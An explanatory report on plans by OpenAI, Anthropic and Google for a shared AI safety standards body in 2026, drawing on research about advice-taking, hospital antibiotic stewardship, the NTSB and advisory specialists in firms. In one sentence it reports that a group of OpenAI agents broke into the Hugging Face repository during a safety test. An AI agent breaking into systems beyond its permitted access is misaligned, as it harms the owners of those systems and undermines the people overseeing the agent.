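# Shared safety bodies for competing AI developers: their staff, authority and influence

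## What a shared safety body is and what was planned in 2026

A shared safety body is an organisation that does safety work for several competing companies and belongs to no single one of them. It may set standards, test products, investigate accidents or advise on releases. Nuclear power, chemicals, medicine and finance have had such bodies for decades. In artificial intelligence, the idea applies to the frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable AI models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind). During 2026, those three went from writing separate policy papers to planning a common standards body.

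Nobody has settled which companies count as frontier AI developers. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes one definition from a framework that Anthropic published in June. To fall under it, a company must train very large models and also pass one of two financial tests: annual AI revenue above $500 million, or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Other proposals go by what a model can do, regardless of the company's size.

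### Basic terms

The most familiar shared safety body is probably the product-testing laboratory. Rival toaster makers send their products to the same laboratory, which runs the same checks on each one and sells no toasters itself.

What a shared safety body can achieve depends a good deal on whether it gives orders or advice. Line authority is the right to give orders that others in the organisation must follow, including the order to stop. A foreman on a building site has this authority. When he sees a loose scaffold, he can send everyone down without having to convince them first. An advisory unit is a group of specialists that can recommend but not order. A company's lawyers, for example, can tell the sales director that a contract is dangerous, but she can still sign it. Older management writing calls such a group a staff unit, where "staff" means advisers rather than employees in general.

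A shared safety body starts without line authority over the developers it serves, because line authority works inside one organisation and the body is outside all of them. Engineers at OpenAI or Google therefore don't have to obey it by default. It can have stop power (the right to delay or block a training run or a release until a condition is met) only if the developers grant it by contract or a legislature grants it by law.

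Finance has a halfway arrangement called a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. The usual example in the AI debate is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. A saver who thinks her broker has cheated her can complain to FINRA, which can fine the broker or bar him from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overrule it. This supervision is a large part of why the arrangement works. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that FINRA enforces statutes that Congress passed as well as standards that the industry wrote, and that federal courts have tied its legitimacy to the Commission's supervision.

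A secondee is an employee whom a member company lends to the shared body for a fixed period. Accountancy firms often do this, for example by sending an auditor to work in a client's office for six months. In a shared AI safety body, the secondee might be an Anthropic engineer who spends a year testing OpenAI's models. OpenAI would understandably want the engineer's skill but worry that the engineer works for a competitor.

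### Why rivals might share safety work, and why they might refuse

Few people know how to test whether a frontier model can plan a cyberattack, and many of them already work for the companies that build the models. The American government has a testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce. Industry insiders doubt that it has the technical expertise and funding to test increasingly complex models, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Their doubts deserve somewhat less weight because they have an interest in an industry-run alternative. Avoiding duplicate work is a stronger argument for a shared body. If three developers each build their own test for whether a model helps with biological weapons, they pay for the work three times and get three results that nobody can compare.

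Accidents give the companies another reason to set up a shared body, because one company's accident usually harms others too. In the summer of 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the open-source repository Hugging Face during a safety test. 李 (2026) counts the break-in among the events that made the industry's search for common standards more urgent, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The US government had also begun to improvise restrictions on new models. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next one. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations that Ramzanali and Lenhart describe. A developer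 that expects more such interventions has reason to prefer a fixed procedure, even a strict one.

The developers also fear being the only one to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that commercial incentives can set off a race to the bottom on safety, and that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. A company that slows down alone loses customers and perhaps its lead, while its rivals go on producing the same risks. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* similarly argues that no single laboratory should decide the pace of AI. A shared body has to do far more to support a joint slowdown than to save developers money on tests. Pooled testing needs only cooperation, but in a joint slowdown each developer must also believe that the others are really slowing.

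Developers also have solid reasons to refuse. Outside testers need a model before its release, and often need to know how the developer trained it and when it plans to sell it, which is the information competitors most want. Competition law also limits collaboration, so Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* advises companies to define any safety collaboration narrowly. If a model passes the shared test and then causes harm, its developer will defend itself by citing the certificate, the body will cite what the developer told it, and the other members' certificates will lose value. An honest incident report, written so that competitors can learn from it, would also be useful to a plaintiff's lawyer.

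The last reason is control. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and holds that each company should answer for its own products, as ETV Bharat reports; Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia calls safety an engineering problem for the companies to solve themselves. Smaller firms worry about being shut out. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he accepts that AI needs guardrails and says the dispute is over who writes them and who gets to take part. A body broad enough to satisfy Gomez would have to include companies that share Zuckerberg's objection to coordination.

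### The Frontier Model Forum

The developers already have one shared body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It is a non-profit association funded by its members. It has its own staff under an executive director, Chris Meserole, who came from the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington.

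The Forum has so far produced mostly reports, grants and agreements. It has published technical papers on how developers can test models for dangerous abilities and write their safety policies. In October 2023 it helped set up an AI Safety Fund with a little over $10 million from the companies and philanthropic donors. That money goes to outside researchers, so it is little guide to the Forum's own running costs. In March 2025 the Forum announced an agreement under which member firms tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. This agreement is probably the most useful example here, because it shows that direct competitors will exchange some safety information when the terms are narrow enough.

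The Forum cannot require a developer to do anything it has not agreed to. A member can ignore a recommendation, release a model without anyone's permission, and resign. No government agency approves or backs the Forum's rules. In the terms above, the Forum is an advisory unit that several competitors share, and is very different from an SRO.

By the autumn of 2026, three of the Forum's four founders were planning a second organisation with much the same stated aims. According to 李, the new body would have more power to act and could take a direct part in testing. Microsoft, the fourth founder, is not among the companies behind the plan, although its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has said that "there is no path forward without regulation" (quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg*, 2026, a repost of an Axios column). 李 also reports that someone who had taken part in the Forum's work was unimpressed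 by the idea of another organisation, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding an institution that may not solve the problem. This is the view of one anonymous person, but the new body's task list does begin with pre-release tests and incident reports, and the companies would probably not put those first if the Forum had settled them in its three years.

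### From policy papers to a common plan

The events of 2026 began with each company writing its own policy documents. In June, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI, which in four years went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic published its framework for federal rules the same month. OpenAI and Google also wrote blueprints, as the advocacy group ARI notes in its own proposal.

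On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for an American standards body that would test the most powerful systems before their release. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk all publicly praised the idea, which is rare in this industry. Two days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the three developers' proposals. Each leader had modelled his proposal on an existing regulator. Dario Amodei of Anthropic chose the Federal Aviation Administration, Hassabis chose FINRA, and Altman chose the International Atomic Energy Agency. They agreed that outsiders should examine frontier models before public release, but disagreed on whether the government alone should have the final say.

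On 23 July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* judged that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a FINRA-style regulator, but they did not. The White House had considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, which then failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李 attributes the failure to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang. The two explanations are broadly compatible, since Ramzanali and Lenhart mention a reported private call in which Zuckerberg told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything further. Congress, with midterm elections due in November,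 was moving slowly.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began discussing a safety standards body before Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The essay made the talks much more visible by calling on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis all backed its direction within the day. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that had grown out of Hassabis's proposal. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told a briefing in Washington that the cooperation had been under way for several weeks.

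### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 24 September the plan acquired a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), which relies on people familiar with the matter, reported that the three companies meant to create the body on their own, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its purpose would be to give the companies that build the most advanced models one common set of safety and security standards. In the fuller retelling by 李, SAFA would have four main functions:

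- to support tests of models by third parties before deployment;
- to set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- to spell out what developers must do to keep the safety promises they have already made voluntarily;
- to accredit independent audit firms and individual auditors.

The third item may matter most, although it looks modest. Every large developer has published safety promises in its own words and with its own thresholds, and an outsider who wants to know whether a company has kept them usually has to rely on the company's own interpretation. A shared interpretation would let others check whether the company has kept its promises.

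When the report appeared, the working group was still discussing names for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. It had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself or only set the terms on which others do. Some members wanted to add tests to those that CAISI already runs, but nobody had worked out how the two organisations would divide the work. SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models need an assessment, but it had no membership rules yet. The group expected Meta and many developers of open-source models to fall outside the first round of assessments, and to come in later if their models reached the threshold. Three of the companies with the most at stake would set that threshold, which would determine which competitors have to be assessed.

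Stan observes that nobody has set out what enforcement powers SAFA would have. The same article says that the companies based the plan on FINRA. That comparison is misleading in one respect, because FINRA has a supervisor and a body of law to enforce, whereas SAFA, as The Information reported it, has neither. SAFA would be a self-regulator in the everyday sense but would not meet the definition of an SRO. Hassabis's July proposal included federal oversight, so the plan lost its supervisor between July and September, when the executive order stalled.

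OpenAI has publicly confirmed that the three companies are working on a standards body, but the body's name, functions and timetable all come from one news report with anonymous sources. The articles that repeat the report do not confirm it, and The Next Web, which published Stan's piece, states that it has not independently verified the report.

Other initiatives overtook the plan in the following weeks. On 29 September six companies, including all three of SAFA's sponsors, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. By early December they had promised the administration that each would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will therefore probably choose their auditors before SAFA can accredit any. In November Anthropic and OpenAI joined eight other AI companies and six governments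 in a "Paris call" that commits them to common technical standards, some independent testing and early warnings. Google did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, so SAFA's sponsors do not all join every common scheme.

Anthropic and OpenAI had also gone back to asking for limits that bind everyone. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments and a government power to stop a training run or hold back a model. In a passage that Ya Libnan reproduces, he argued that only a statute would make every company comply. On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI systems may become relative to humans. Several bills in Congress would make audits and incident reports compulsory,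 but none has become law, according to *United States*, a survey of the rules by Tam, a lawyer.

SAFA was still a plan in early December 2026. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly aiming for early 2027, and no known statement from any of them supports a news aggregator's description of SAFA in October as already launched. On 2 December, Ramzanali and Lenhart still listed a FINRA for AI among the ideas that policymakers and pundits had floated.

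## When decision-makers follow expert advice they are free to ignore

If SAFA opens with only the functions reported so far, it will be able to set standards and accredit auditors, but anything more will depend on whether executives choose to follow its advice. Psychologists have studied that choice in the laboratory since the 1990s. Hospitals allow a useful comparison outside the laboratory, because infection specialists can overrule other doctors in some hospitals but only advise them in others. Advice changes behaviour in both settings, though laboratory volunteers usually give it less weight than they should, and powerful people may give it the least.

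### How to measure the effect of advice

Psychologists call the standard experiment the judge-advisor system. The "judge" is the person who decides, and the adviser offers an opinion but has no say in the outcome. The experiment has three steps:

1. The judge makes an estimate alone, for example of the distance between two cities.
2. The experimenter shows the judge an adviser's estimate of the same quantity.
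3. The judge gives a final estimate, which may be the same as the first.

The experimenter then calculates the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance to the adviser's estimate that the judge has moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and 1 means the judge adopted it completely. Suppose a manager puts the chance of a serious incident after a product launch at 2%, a safety adviser says 10%, and the manager settles on 4%. The manager moved 2 percentage points of a possible 8, so the weight is 0.25. This figure can understate the change for rare events. Here the manager doubled the estimate, which on a logarithmic scale is about 43% of the way to the adviser's fivefold increase.

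Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, attribute the usual result to "egocentric discounting", the tendency of people to give their own opinion more weight than the adviser's. In their first study, 25 Israeli students estimated the dates of historical events and gave the advice an average weight of 0.29. Bonaccio and Dalal reviewed the field in 2006 and found the same tendency across many experiments, but thought more results were needed before pooling them statistically.

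*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 346 results from 129 separate samples, with 17,296 participants. The average weight of advice was 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.42. The true figure is probably a little lower, because the paper's checks suggested that some studies with low weights were never published.

The argument that people should move further rests on arithmetic. If the true chance of an incident in the example is 7%, the manager's 2% is off by 5 points and the adviser's 10% is off by 3. Their average, 6%, is off by only 1, because the two errors lie on opposite sides of the truth and partly cancel. When both people err on the same side, the error of the average is still no larger than the mean of their two errors. A judge who cannot tell which of two equally informed people is closer therefore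 does well to average the two estimates, giving the advice a weight of 0.5. If the adviser knows more than the judge, the weight should be higher.

The thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* accepts that volunteers in these experiments would earn more if they took more advice, but argues that they discount it out of habits formed in a world where too much trust can be very harmful. An AI developer could defend discounting a shared safety body's advice in the same way. Advisers in the experiments have no reason to mislead anyone, but a developer might think that a body employing secondees from its competitors does.

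People also vary widely around the average. *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) cites an earlier finding that the weights people give to advice cluster around 0, 0.5 and 1. Many people ignore a piece of advice, many move about halfway towards it, and some adopt it in full. A shared safety body is therefore more likely to see one developer accept a warning in full and another carry on as before than to see every executive move two-fifths of the way.

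### What makes people give advice more weight

The adviser's apparent quality matters most. Bailey and colleagues grouped the experiments by how the researchers had described the adviser. Judges moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the description suggested it was poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice was good. Of the factors the analysis tested together, only this one independently affected the overall weight judges gave to advice. The judges' age, sex and national culture made no measurable difference.

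These small differences in weight can change a decision. Suppose the manager's company postpones any launch with a 5% or greater chance of a serious incident. The manager first estimates the chance at 2%, then hears 10% from the adviser. If the manager gives the advice a weight of 0.32, the revised estimate is about 4.6% and the manager launches. If the adviser's reputation raises the weight to 0.48, the revised estimate is about 5.8% and the manager postpones, even though the danger and the advice are the same.

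Bailey and colleagues warn that people lose the benefit of advice when they underrate an accurate adviser or give too much weight to an inaccurate one who sounds impressive. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that decision-makers form a view of an adviser quickly, and that advisers can lose a good reputation more easily than they can gain one. A new safety body that starts with a confident false alarm could take years to rebuild its reputation.

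When the adviser's description was neutral, judges gave more weight to advice on uncertain or subjective matters than to advice on facts with one correct answer. In the individual samples, people who estimated distances or counted coins often gave advice a weight between 0.2 and 0.4, while those who forecast coffee sales gave it between 0.5 and 0.7. Estimating the chance that a new AI model will cause an accident is more like forecasting sales than counting coins, which is mildly encouraging for a safety adviser.

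However, in *Receiving other people's advice* (Yaniv, 2004), participants who knew more about the subject discounted advice more, and all participants gave advice less weight the further it was from their own first opinion. AI executives know a great deal about their own models. The most important warnings are also the furthest from the company's view, because the adviser thinks the risk is many times greater than the company does.

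Decision-makers who feel sure of themselves take less advice, and Tost and colleagues cite several studies in which advisers who expressed more confidence had more influence. A testing team that reports "somewhere between 3% and 15%, and our method is new" has described its knowledge accurately, but a consultant who says "2%, no question" may carry more weight in the meeting. This reward for sounding sure is worrying because confidence and accuracy often go together only weakly, as See, Morrison and colleagues (2011) note in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*.

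According to Yaniv (2012), people give outside opinions about the same total weight whether they hear two, four or eight of them. Eight auditors who send separate letters may therefore have no more effect than two. They might have more effect if they agreed on one finding, because several of the studies that Bailey and colleagues classed as using high-quality advice described that advice as the average of many people's estimates.

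People may discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but see only the adviser's conclusion. An adviser can narrow this gap by giving its reasons too. A developer that receives the test transcripts can see its own model behaving dangerously, which is much more evidence than a score alone.

Gino reported in 2008 that participants used paid advice more than free advice even though it was no better, and she compared this to finishing a bad meal because you paid for it. A safety body that charges for each assessment might gain a little attention for its advice. But a company that pays for advice can often choose who gives it, a risk the experiment left out.

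### Powerful people may listen less

Most of these experiments used students, who had no authority over anyone. There is some evidence that power makes people less willing to take advice, so an executive who decides on a release may be less willing to take it than the students were.

See and colleagues first surveyed 208 people who were about to start a business degree, most of whom still had full-time jobs. Participants rated their power at work, including their say over pay and hiring, and their confidence in their own judgement. About four coworkers per participant rated how far that person took colleagues' views into account. People with more power took less advice, and their greater confidence seemed to explain much of the difference. The effect was small, with a standardised coefficient of −0.12, and the simple correlation of −0.09 was too weak to distinguish from chance. Participants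 were 28 years old on average, so few are likely to have been running companies.

A second study used the judge-advisor experiment. See and colleagues asked 63 undergraduates to estimate the tuition fees of seven universities, then showed them the true fees, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars, but presented as a fellow student's answers. On average, the undergraduates moved their estimates only 45% of the way towards these figures, and those who felt more powerful in daily life moved theirs less. In two further experiments, the researchers made some participants feel powerful, and these participants also took less advice. In the last experiment, their final answers were less accurate too.

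Tost and colleagues found much larger effects. They asked some students to write four or five sentences about a time when they had power over someone, and others about a time when someone had power over them. In the first and third experiments, a control group described a trip to the supermarket. The students then estimated people's weight from photographs, or the value of coins in a jar, and received an adviser's estimate. The table gives the share of estimates in which the students ignored the advice completely.

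| Tost and colleagues' experiment | Adviser | Felt powerful | Felt powerless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (107 students) | A previous participant | 65.6% | 25.7% |
| 2 (132 students) | Inexperienced | 67.7% | 23.3% |
| 2 (132 students) | Had practised ten times | 75.5% | 9.4% |
| 3 (199 students) | Average performer | 53.3% | 31.0% |
| 3 (199 students) | In the top 5% | 56.0% | 6.7% |

The students who felt powerless listened more to better advisers. Those who felt powerful ignored good and bad advisers about equally. Tost and colleagues attribute this to rivalry. In the third experiment, the students who felt powerful reported stronger competitive feelings than those who felt powerless when the adviser was an expert, but not when the adviser was average. In a fourth experiment, powerful participants who were encouraged to feel cooperative towards the adviser gave experts more weight than novices.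 If this explanation is right, an expert from one AI company is close to the worst adviser a shared body could send to the head of another.

There are good reasons to doubt the size of these effects. In the second experiment, a few sentences of writing separated an average weight of 0.14 from one of 0.63, a very large difference for such a small intervention. See and colleagues found a far weaker link among people who held power in real jobs. Harvard University has also found that Gino committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. Its findings did not concern this paper or the 2008 work on paid advice, but both should be independently replicated before anyone designs an institution around them. It's reasonable to assume that power makes people somewhat less open to advice, but not to rely on any particular number.

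### Persuading doctors and restricting them

Hospital infection specialists want other doctors to prescribe fewer unnecessary antibiotics, because bacteria become resistant to overused drugs. This partly resembles AI safety, because the treating doctor wants to protect one patient, while much of the harm from resistance falls on other people later. Some hospitals only let the specialists advise, while others let them block a prescription, so researchers can compare the two approaches.

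Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, first published a review of such programmes in 2005. A 2013 update, *Interventions to improve antibiotic prescribing practices for hospital inpatients* (Davey, Brown and colleagues), included 89 studies of 95 programmes. It separated persuasive measures, such as teaching, reminders and feedback on a doctor's past prescriptions, from restrictive ones. Under a restrictive programme, a doctor might need an expert's approval to prescribe certain drugs, or the hospital might remove them from the ward's cupboard.

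Restrictive programmes improved antibiotic prescribing faster than persuasive ones. After one month, the improvement was 32% larger under restriction, according to SUPPORT Summaries' *What is the effectiveness of interventions to improve antibiotic prescribing practices* (2016), a digest of the review. At 6, 12 and 24 months there was little or no difference. The change in infections with resistant or otherwise troublesome bacteria was 53% larger under restriction at six months, but restriction had no clear advantage at a year or later.

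The confidence interval for the one-month figure runs from 2% to 61%, so the early advantage could be trivial or very large. The reviewers also compared different hospitals, some using persuasion and others restriction, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. SUPPORT Summaries rates the certainty of the evidence as low. Even so, the results don't support the common assumption that experts who can only advise always achieve less than experts who can forbid.

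The 2017 update covered 221 studies, 58 of them randomised trials. Its reviewers replaced persuasion with a broader category, enablement, which means making it easier for doctors to prescribe well, for instance through advice or feedback. Cochrane's *Improving how physicians working in hospital settings prescribe antibiotics* reports the results of 29 randomised trials, most of which tested enablement. The share of patients whose treatment followed the hospital's policy rose from 43% to 58%. Antibiotic courses became about two days shorter, from an average of 11 days, and the death rate was 11% with or without a programme. Advice worked in these trials, although about two in five patients still received treatment that didn't follow the policy.

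Enablement and restriction each improved prescribing, and restriction worked better when hospitals combined it with enablement. Enablement was more effective when it included feedback on performance, yet only 4 of its 23 randomised trials included any. This suggests that a shared safety body could make its advice more effective, with little effort and no legal power, by going back to each developer after a release and showing it how its decisions turned out.

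Seven studies raised concerns that restriction delayed treatment and damaged trust between infection specialists and ward doctors. The reviewers had low certainty about this too, but both effects are plausible. A doctor with a feverish patient at midnight can't wait for a committee, and one who expects a refusal may stop calling the specialists. *What every intensivist must know about antimicrobial stewardship* warns that restriction may be especially risky in intensive care, where patients need antibiotics quickly.

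Some hospitals avoid the delay. *Impact of an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program on the Incidence of Carbapenem Resistant Gram-Negative Bacilli* describes a programme in Andalusia in which the pharmacy released carbapenems, a group of powerful antibiotics, as soon as a doctor ordered them. An expert reviewed the case the same day or on the next working day. Almost 98% of the prescribers said they were satisfied with this. Reviewing a decision afterwards works when someone can reverse it the next morning, as with a course of tablets or perhaps a limited trial of an AI model with a few customers, but it suits the publication of a model's weights very badly because nobody can recall the copies.

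The same difference makes the one-month result more important for AI developers. Hospitals make thousands of prescribing decisions, so a programme that takes six months to catch up still delivers most of its benefit. A frontier developer makes a few large release decisions a year. If an advisory body needs six months to become persuasive, the release it was worried about may already have happened, and the early advantage of restriction would then matter most.

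The effect of persuasion may also fade when the advisers leave. In a university hospital in southern Italy, the pandemic interrupted a purely educational programme on antibiotic use. *The Impact of the SARS-Cov2 Pandemic on a Persuasive Educational Antimicrobial Stewardship Program* reports that the use of broad-spectrum antibiotics then rose significantly in some units, but not in wards where the programme had run for more than 30 months. The pandemic changed much else in the hospital, so the evidence is only suggestive, but it is a reason to fund an advisory body for several years before judging it.

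### Acceptance rates and the National Transportation Safety Board

Outside the laboratory, advisers rarely know what decision-makers believed before hearing their advice. So they tend to measure their influence by the acceptance rate, the share of their recommendations that decision-makers carry out.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes and other serious transport accidents, is the best-known safety body that relies on recommendations. It can't ground an aircraft, change a rule or fine anyone; those powers belong to regulators such as the Federal Aviation Administration. When the NTSB sends a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the law gives the department 90 days to reply in writing and explain any refusal. The NTSB then judges whether the response is acceptable and keeps a public record. By its own long-standing count, recipients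 have accepted roughly four-fifths of its recommendations.

This figure is high for an agency that can't give orders, but it is hard to interpret because the NTSB chooses what to recommend. Advisers can raise their acceptance rate by asking only for what the recipient is ready to grant. Suppose two safety bodies each make 20 recommendations. The first asks for clearer manuals and extra training sessions, and the companies accept 16 (80%). The second asks for expensive redesigns and delayed launches, and the companies accept 10 (50%). The second body has probably prevented more accidents, despite its lower acceptance rate.

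The NTSB has also asked for difficult changes. In 1970, after a head-on train collision in Connecticut, it began to press for technology that stops a train automatically when the driver fails to. The railways resisted for decades because of the cost. Congress finally required such systems on many lines in 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them at the end of 2020. The NTSB's persistence helped bring a solution to Congress's attention, but a recommendation alone did not get it built. An acceptance rate gives a recommendation that took half a century to carry out the same weight as one for a quick correction to a checklist.

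Acceptance rates have the same problem in hospitals. *Ongoing Strategies to Improve Antimicrobial Utilization in Hospitals across the Middle East and North Africa* reports that doctors in an Iranian hospital accepted 80.2% of a pharmacist's 167 recommendations about antibiotics. Patients' average stay also fell from 16.1 to 11.6 days, which is better evidence than the acceptance rate, though other changes in the hospital may have contributed. *Sustainability and Impact of an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program on Broad-Spectrum Antibiotic Consumption*, a study of a South Korean hospital, measured acceptance and drug use but acknowledges that it did not assess deaths or length of stay.

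Whether decision-makers accept advice can also depend on how advisers deliver it. In Lebanon, specialists discussed each recommendation with the treating team. *The Impact of a Post-Prescription Review and Feedback Antimicrobial Stewardship Program* suggests that these discussions may explain why doctors accepted more of the recommendations than in programmes that rely on computer alerts. This explanation is plausible, since people can dismiss an alert without reading it, but the study did not test the two methods against each other.

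A shared safety body could improve on the plain acceptance rate by borrowing from the judge-advisor experiment. Before revealing its own assessment, it could ask the developer to write down its risk estimate and plans. Any later change would then be visible, and the body could not take credit for what the developer already intended to do. The body could also sort its recommendations by cost before sending them, and publish a separate acceptance rate for the expensive ones.

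### Executives under commercial pressure

The tendency to discount advice probably carries over to executives. The meta-analysis found no difference between students and other participants. In one of its samples, 199 professionals from Chile and the Netherlands gave advice a weight of 0.40, close to the overall average. However, they were estimating the cost of holidays and furniture, and none of them risked losing a market by following the advice.

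The experiments also leave out much of what happens inside a company. Bailey and colleagues excluded results from groups and pairs, whereas a release decision usually involves several executives and often a board. Most of the judges dealt with an anonymous adviser, while a shared body would meet the same few people year after year. Repeated contact could build trust, or it could make the advisers reluctant to spoil a good relationship, a danger familiar to a firm's own safety staff.

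A more serious difference is that the weight of advice measures what people believe, and executives can believe a warning and still go ahead. Suppose the launch in the earlier example is worth $200 million to the company and a serious incident would cost it $4 billion. The company breaks even at a 5% chance of an incident, so a manager who accepts the adviser's figure of 10% will postpone. Now suppose a competitor is about to launch a similar product, and launching first is worth $480 million. The break-even point rises to 12%, so the manager can adopt the adviser's estimate completely, with a weight of 1, and still launch.

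Damage to other people widens the gap. If the incident would do $20 billion of damage and the company would pay only $4 billion of it, the expected total loss is $400 million even at the manager's original estimate of 2%. In the first case, where no competitor is close, that is twice what the launch is worth to the company, yet launching would still be profitable for the company. Better advice can't correct this, because the manager and the adviser may already agree on every fact.

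Doctors face a milder version of the same conflict, because much of the harm from resistant bacteria falls on people other than their current patients. Advice still influenced them, which is a reason not to dismiss it for AI companies. But a doctor who prescribes a shorter course of antibiotics doesn't lose patients to another hospital, and in the trials, prescribing fewer antibiotics did not appear to harm patients. An AI company that delays a release for three months may lose customers, staff and investors to a competitor that doesn't delay.

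Advice is therefore most useful where a developer wants to avoid an accident and doesn't know how likely it is or how to prevent it. This is the case when a test reveals an unknown weakness in a model's safeguards, especially if the repair takes only days. Advice is much less useful where the developer already understands the danger and expects to profit by accepting it. A duty to answer each recommendation in writing, like the Department of Transportation's duty to answer the NTSB, would at least help outsiders tell these cases apart. They could then judge whether a company disputes the risk and needs better evidence, or accepts the risk, launches anyway and needs a different incentive.

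## What advisory units and centres of excellence achieve inside firms

Safety officers, risk managers and other specialists in large firms and government agencies have worked for decades beside the people who run operations, usually in advisory units. Their experience can show how advisers fare over many years, which experiments on single decisions can't. How much these units achieve seems to depend heavily on who pays and promotes their staff, and on whether anyone senior wants their advice.

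### Why factory specialists gave way

The American sociologist Melville Dalton published the classic account in 1950, in *Conflicts Between Staff and Line Managerial Officers*. He had studied three industrial plants, partly by working in them. The specialists there, such as engineers, chemists and accountants, were younger than the production managers, had more schooling and expected to rise quickly. Many production managers had worked their way up from the shop floor and resented suggestions from people who had never run a department. If a specialist found a cheaper way to do a job, the foreman's superiors might also ask why the foreman hadn't found it first.

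Formally, the specialists answered to top management, but they needed the production managers' goodwill. To justify its cost, a specialist unit had to get production managers to adopt its ideas. Nobody rose to a senior specialist post without the approval of senior production managers. Production also offered more top jobs and better pay, so ambitious specialists often hoped to transfer there and didn't want a reputation for causing trouble.

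The specialists therefore bargained with production managers: they overlooked broken rules and dropped unwelcome proposals, and in return the managers listened to them. At one plant, which Dalton called Milo, senior executives also used the specialists unofficially to learn about irregularities on the shop floor. Foremen who knew this had good reason to tell the specialists as little as possible.

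Pondy (1967), in *Organizational Conflict*, groups disputes between specialists and the managers they advise with wage negotiations and budget fights, as bargaining over scarce resources. If he is right, changing what the specialists need from those managers would help, while team-building exercises would do little.

Dalton's evidence is one observer's reading of three plants in the 1940s. The friction was not limited to those plants, since a separate study of twelve companies found only one in which specialists and line managers both clearly knew what to expect from each other. Dalton's explanation also suggests a simple question that anyone judging an advisory unit can ask: whose approval do the specialists need for their next job? In a shared safety body, a tester who hopes to work for OpenAI next year is in much the same position as Dalton's engineers.

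### How specialists without authority gain influence

Some specialists do better than those in Dalton's study. For *In Their Profession's Service* (2013), Thibault Daudigeos studied the occupational safety managers of a multinational construction company, who lacked the authority to impose safe practices on the people running the building sites. They gained influence by building legitimacy, so that colleagues came to accept their right to a say in how the work was done, and by using what Daudigeos calls unobtrusive tactics, which avoid an open contest with the managers in charge. For example, a safety manager might get a scaffold inspection written into the standard site plan, so that the site manager carries it out routinely and nobody has to argue for it each time.

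Matthew Hall, Anette Mikes and Yuval Millo followed risk managers at two British banks for five years. *How do risk managers become influential?* (2014) describes how these managers built and maintained personal connections with decision-makers. They also adopted, used and reworked tools, which could be as simple as a form or a regular report. The study calls this toolmaking. Its main claim is that earlier research had neglected tools and concentrated on formal structures and personal connections.

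The two banks make a useful comparison because their risk departments had the same formal influence. Mikes, Hall and Millo (2013), in *How experts gain influence*, call the banks Saxon and Anglo. Saxon's risk managers took part in critical work throughout the bank, while Anglo's had little visibility outside their own areas of expertise. The article attributes the difference to four skills, in all of which Saxon's managers were strong:

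- trailblazing, or looking constantly for important issues to which a risk manager could add something;
- toolmaking, for example a quarterly risk report that carried their expertise to other departments;
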